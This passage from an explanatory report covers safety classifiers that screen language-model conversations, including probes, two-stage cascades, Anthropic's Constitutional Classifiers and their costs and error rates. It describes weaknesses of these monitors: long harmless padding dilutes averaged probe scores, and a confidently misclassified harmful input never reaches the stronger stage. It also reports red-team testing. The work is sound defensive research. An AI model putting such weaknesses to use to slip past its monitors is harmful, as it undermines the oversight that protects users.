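| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Probe that takes the highest score over short stretches | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Learned-weight probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 2.38% |

A probe that averages over all tokens misses a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. These inputs are atypical because they are longer than any in the training data. Escalation wouldn't necessarily help, because averaging can push the score below the lower threshold, and then Flash never receives the request.

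Training on long inputs solved the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Taking the highest score over short stretches of text worked almost as well and needed only short training examples, but it raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long inputs, compared with 0.7% for Flash. This shows that a better-designed student can avoid some out-of-range failures without any deliberation.

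The overall error in the table can be low even when a classifier misses many harmful requests. It is a weighted average in which a given rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the same rate of missed harmful requests. The probe that the researchers selected for further tests, the fifth in the table, missed 26% of conversations that became harmful over several turns, while Flash missed 14%. But the probe, a small trained classifier, wrongly flagged only 6.7% of legitimate questions about computer security, compared with 14.1% for Flash, a large model working from instructions.

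### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic's first system of this kind ran separate classifiers over the input and output of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) states that these increases limited where the company could use the system.

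In the new system, a probe checks all conversations and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with the verdict of a larger classifier that reads the request and the answer together. These checks add about 1% in computation, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* puts at one-fortieth of what the larger classifier would need to check every conversation. In one month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

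The refusal rate can stay low even if the first stage is inaccurate, because a false alarm there only leads to another check. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* reports that the first-stage probe flags about 5.5% of conversations. If nearly all of these are harmless, the second stage clears about 99 of every 100 flagged conversations. Developers can therefore set the probe to flag more conversations so that it misses fewer harmful ones.

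An earlier study from the company, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, explains the economics. They calculate the cost of a cascade as

cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage,

where f is the fraction of harmless inputs that the first stage passes on. Harmful inputs are too rare to affect the total. If a probe adds 0.1% to the cost of running the main model, the second stage costs as much as the main model, and f is 5%, the cascade adds 5.1%. In their tests on requests about biological weapons, the best cascades cost less than a tenth as much as using the large classifier on everything, without a significant loss in performance.

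Some of these cascades were slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two stages make different errors, so the probe removes more of the large classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections. Anthropic similarly found that the probe and the larger classifier detect different things. Rao and Callison-Burch found the opposite for JEV. This may be because a probe reads another model's internal state while JEV reads text, but no one has compared the two on the same cases.

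Cunningham and colleagues also point out the design's main weakness, which is that a harmful input never reaches the stronger classifier if the first stage confidently classifies it as harmless. They warn that good results on a fixed test may not hold against people who deliberately look for such inputs. Anthropic later had testers spend more than 1,700 hours trying to break the new system. They found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

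These systems are only partial evidence about deliberation. OpenAI's second stage reasons in writing, but Anthropic's is a larger classifier, and Google's is a general model that reads instructions. They do show that developers can run a more compute-intensive check on a small share of traffic.

Developers could estimate how many confident errors the fast judge makes by also sending a random sample of accepted cases to the slow judge. In the invented example with 700 accepted cases, checking 70 would find about two of the 20 errors if the slow judge got those cases right. That would be enough to reveal a problem, but rarer errors are much harder to find. If one accepted case in 10,000 is a serious mistake, developers would have to check about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing one. The check would also miss any errors that both judges make.

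### Choosing the mode in advance

A cascade always runs the fast judge first. A router instead chooses between a fast mode and a reasoning mode based on the question, before either has produced an answer. This saves the computation of the fast attempt, which is usually small, but the router can't use the best available sign of difficulty, the fast model's confidence in its own answer. The hybrid judge by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, for example, is a cascade within a single model, because it switches to reasoning based on the probabilities of its fast verdict.

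Developers can also choose the amount of reasoning by hand. The gpt-oss-safeguard models have low, medium and high settings, and a developer could use the high setting only for the most serious policies. This choice depends on the cost of an error, which routers and confidence thresholds don't include by default, though a threshold can be set to reflect it. If a wrong verdict costs $50, escalation costs 20 cents, and the slow judge is always right, escalation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fast error is above 0.4%. If a wrong verdict costs $1, the limit is 20%. A limit as low as 0.4% requires confidence estimates that are accurate to a fraction of a percentage point, which none of the judges here has been shown to provide.
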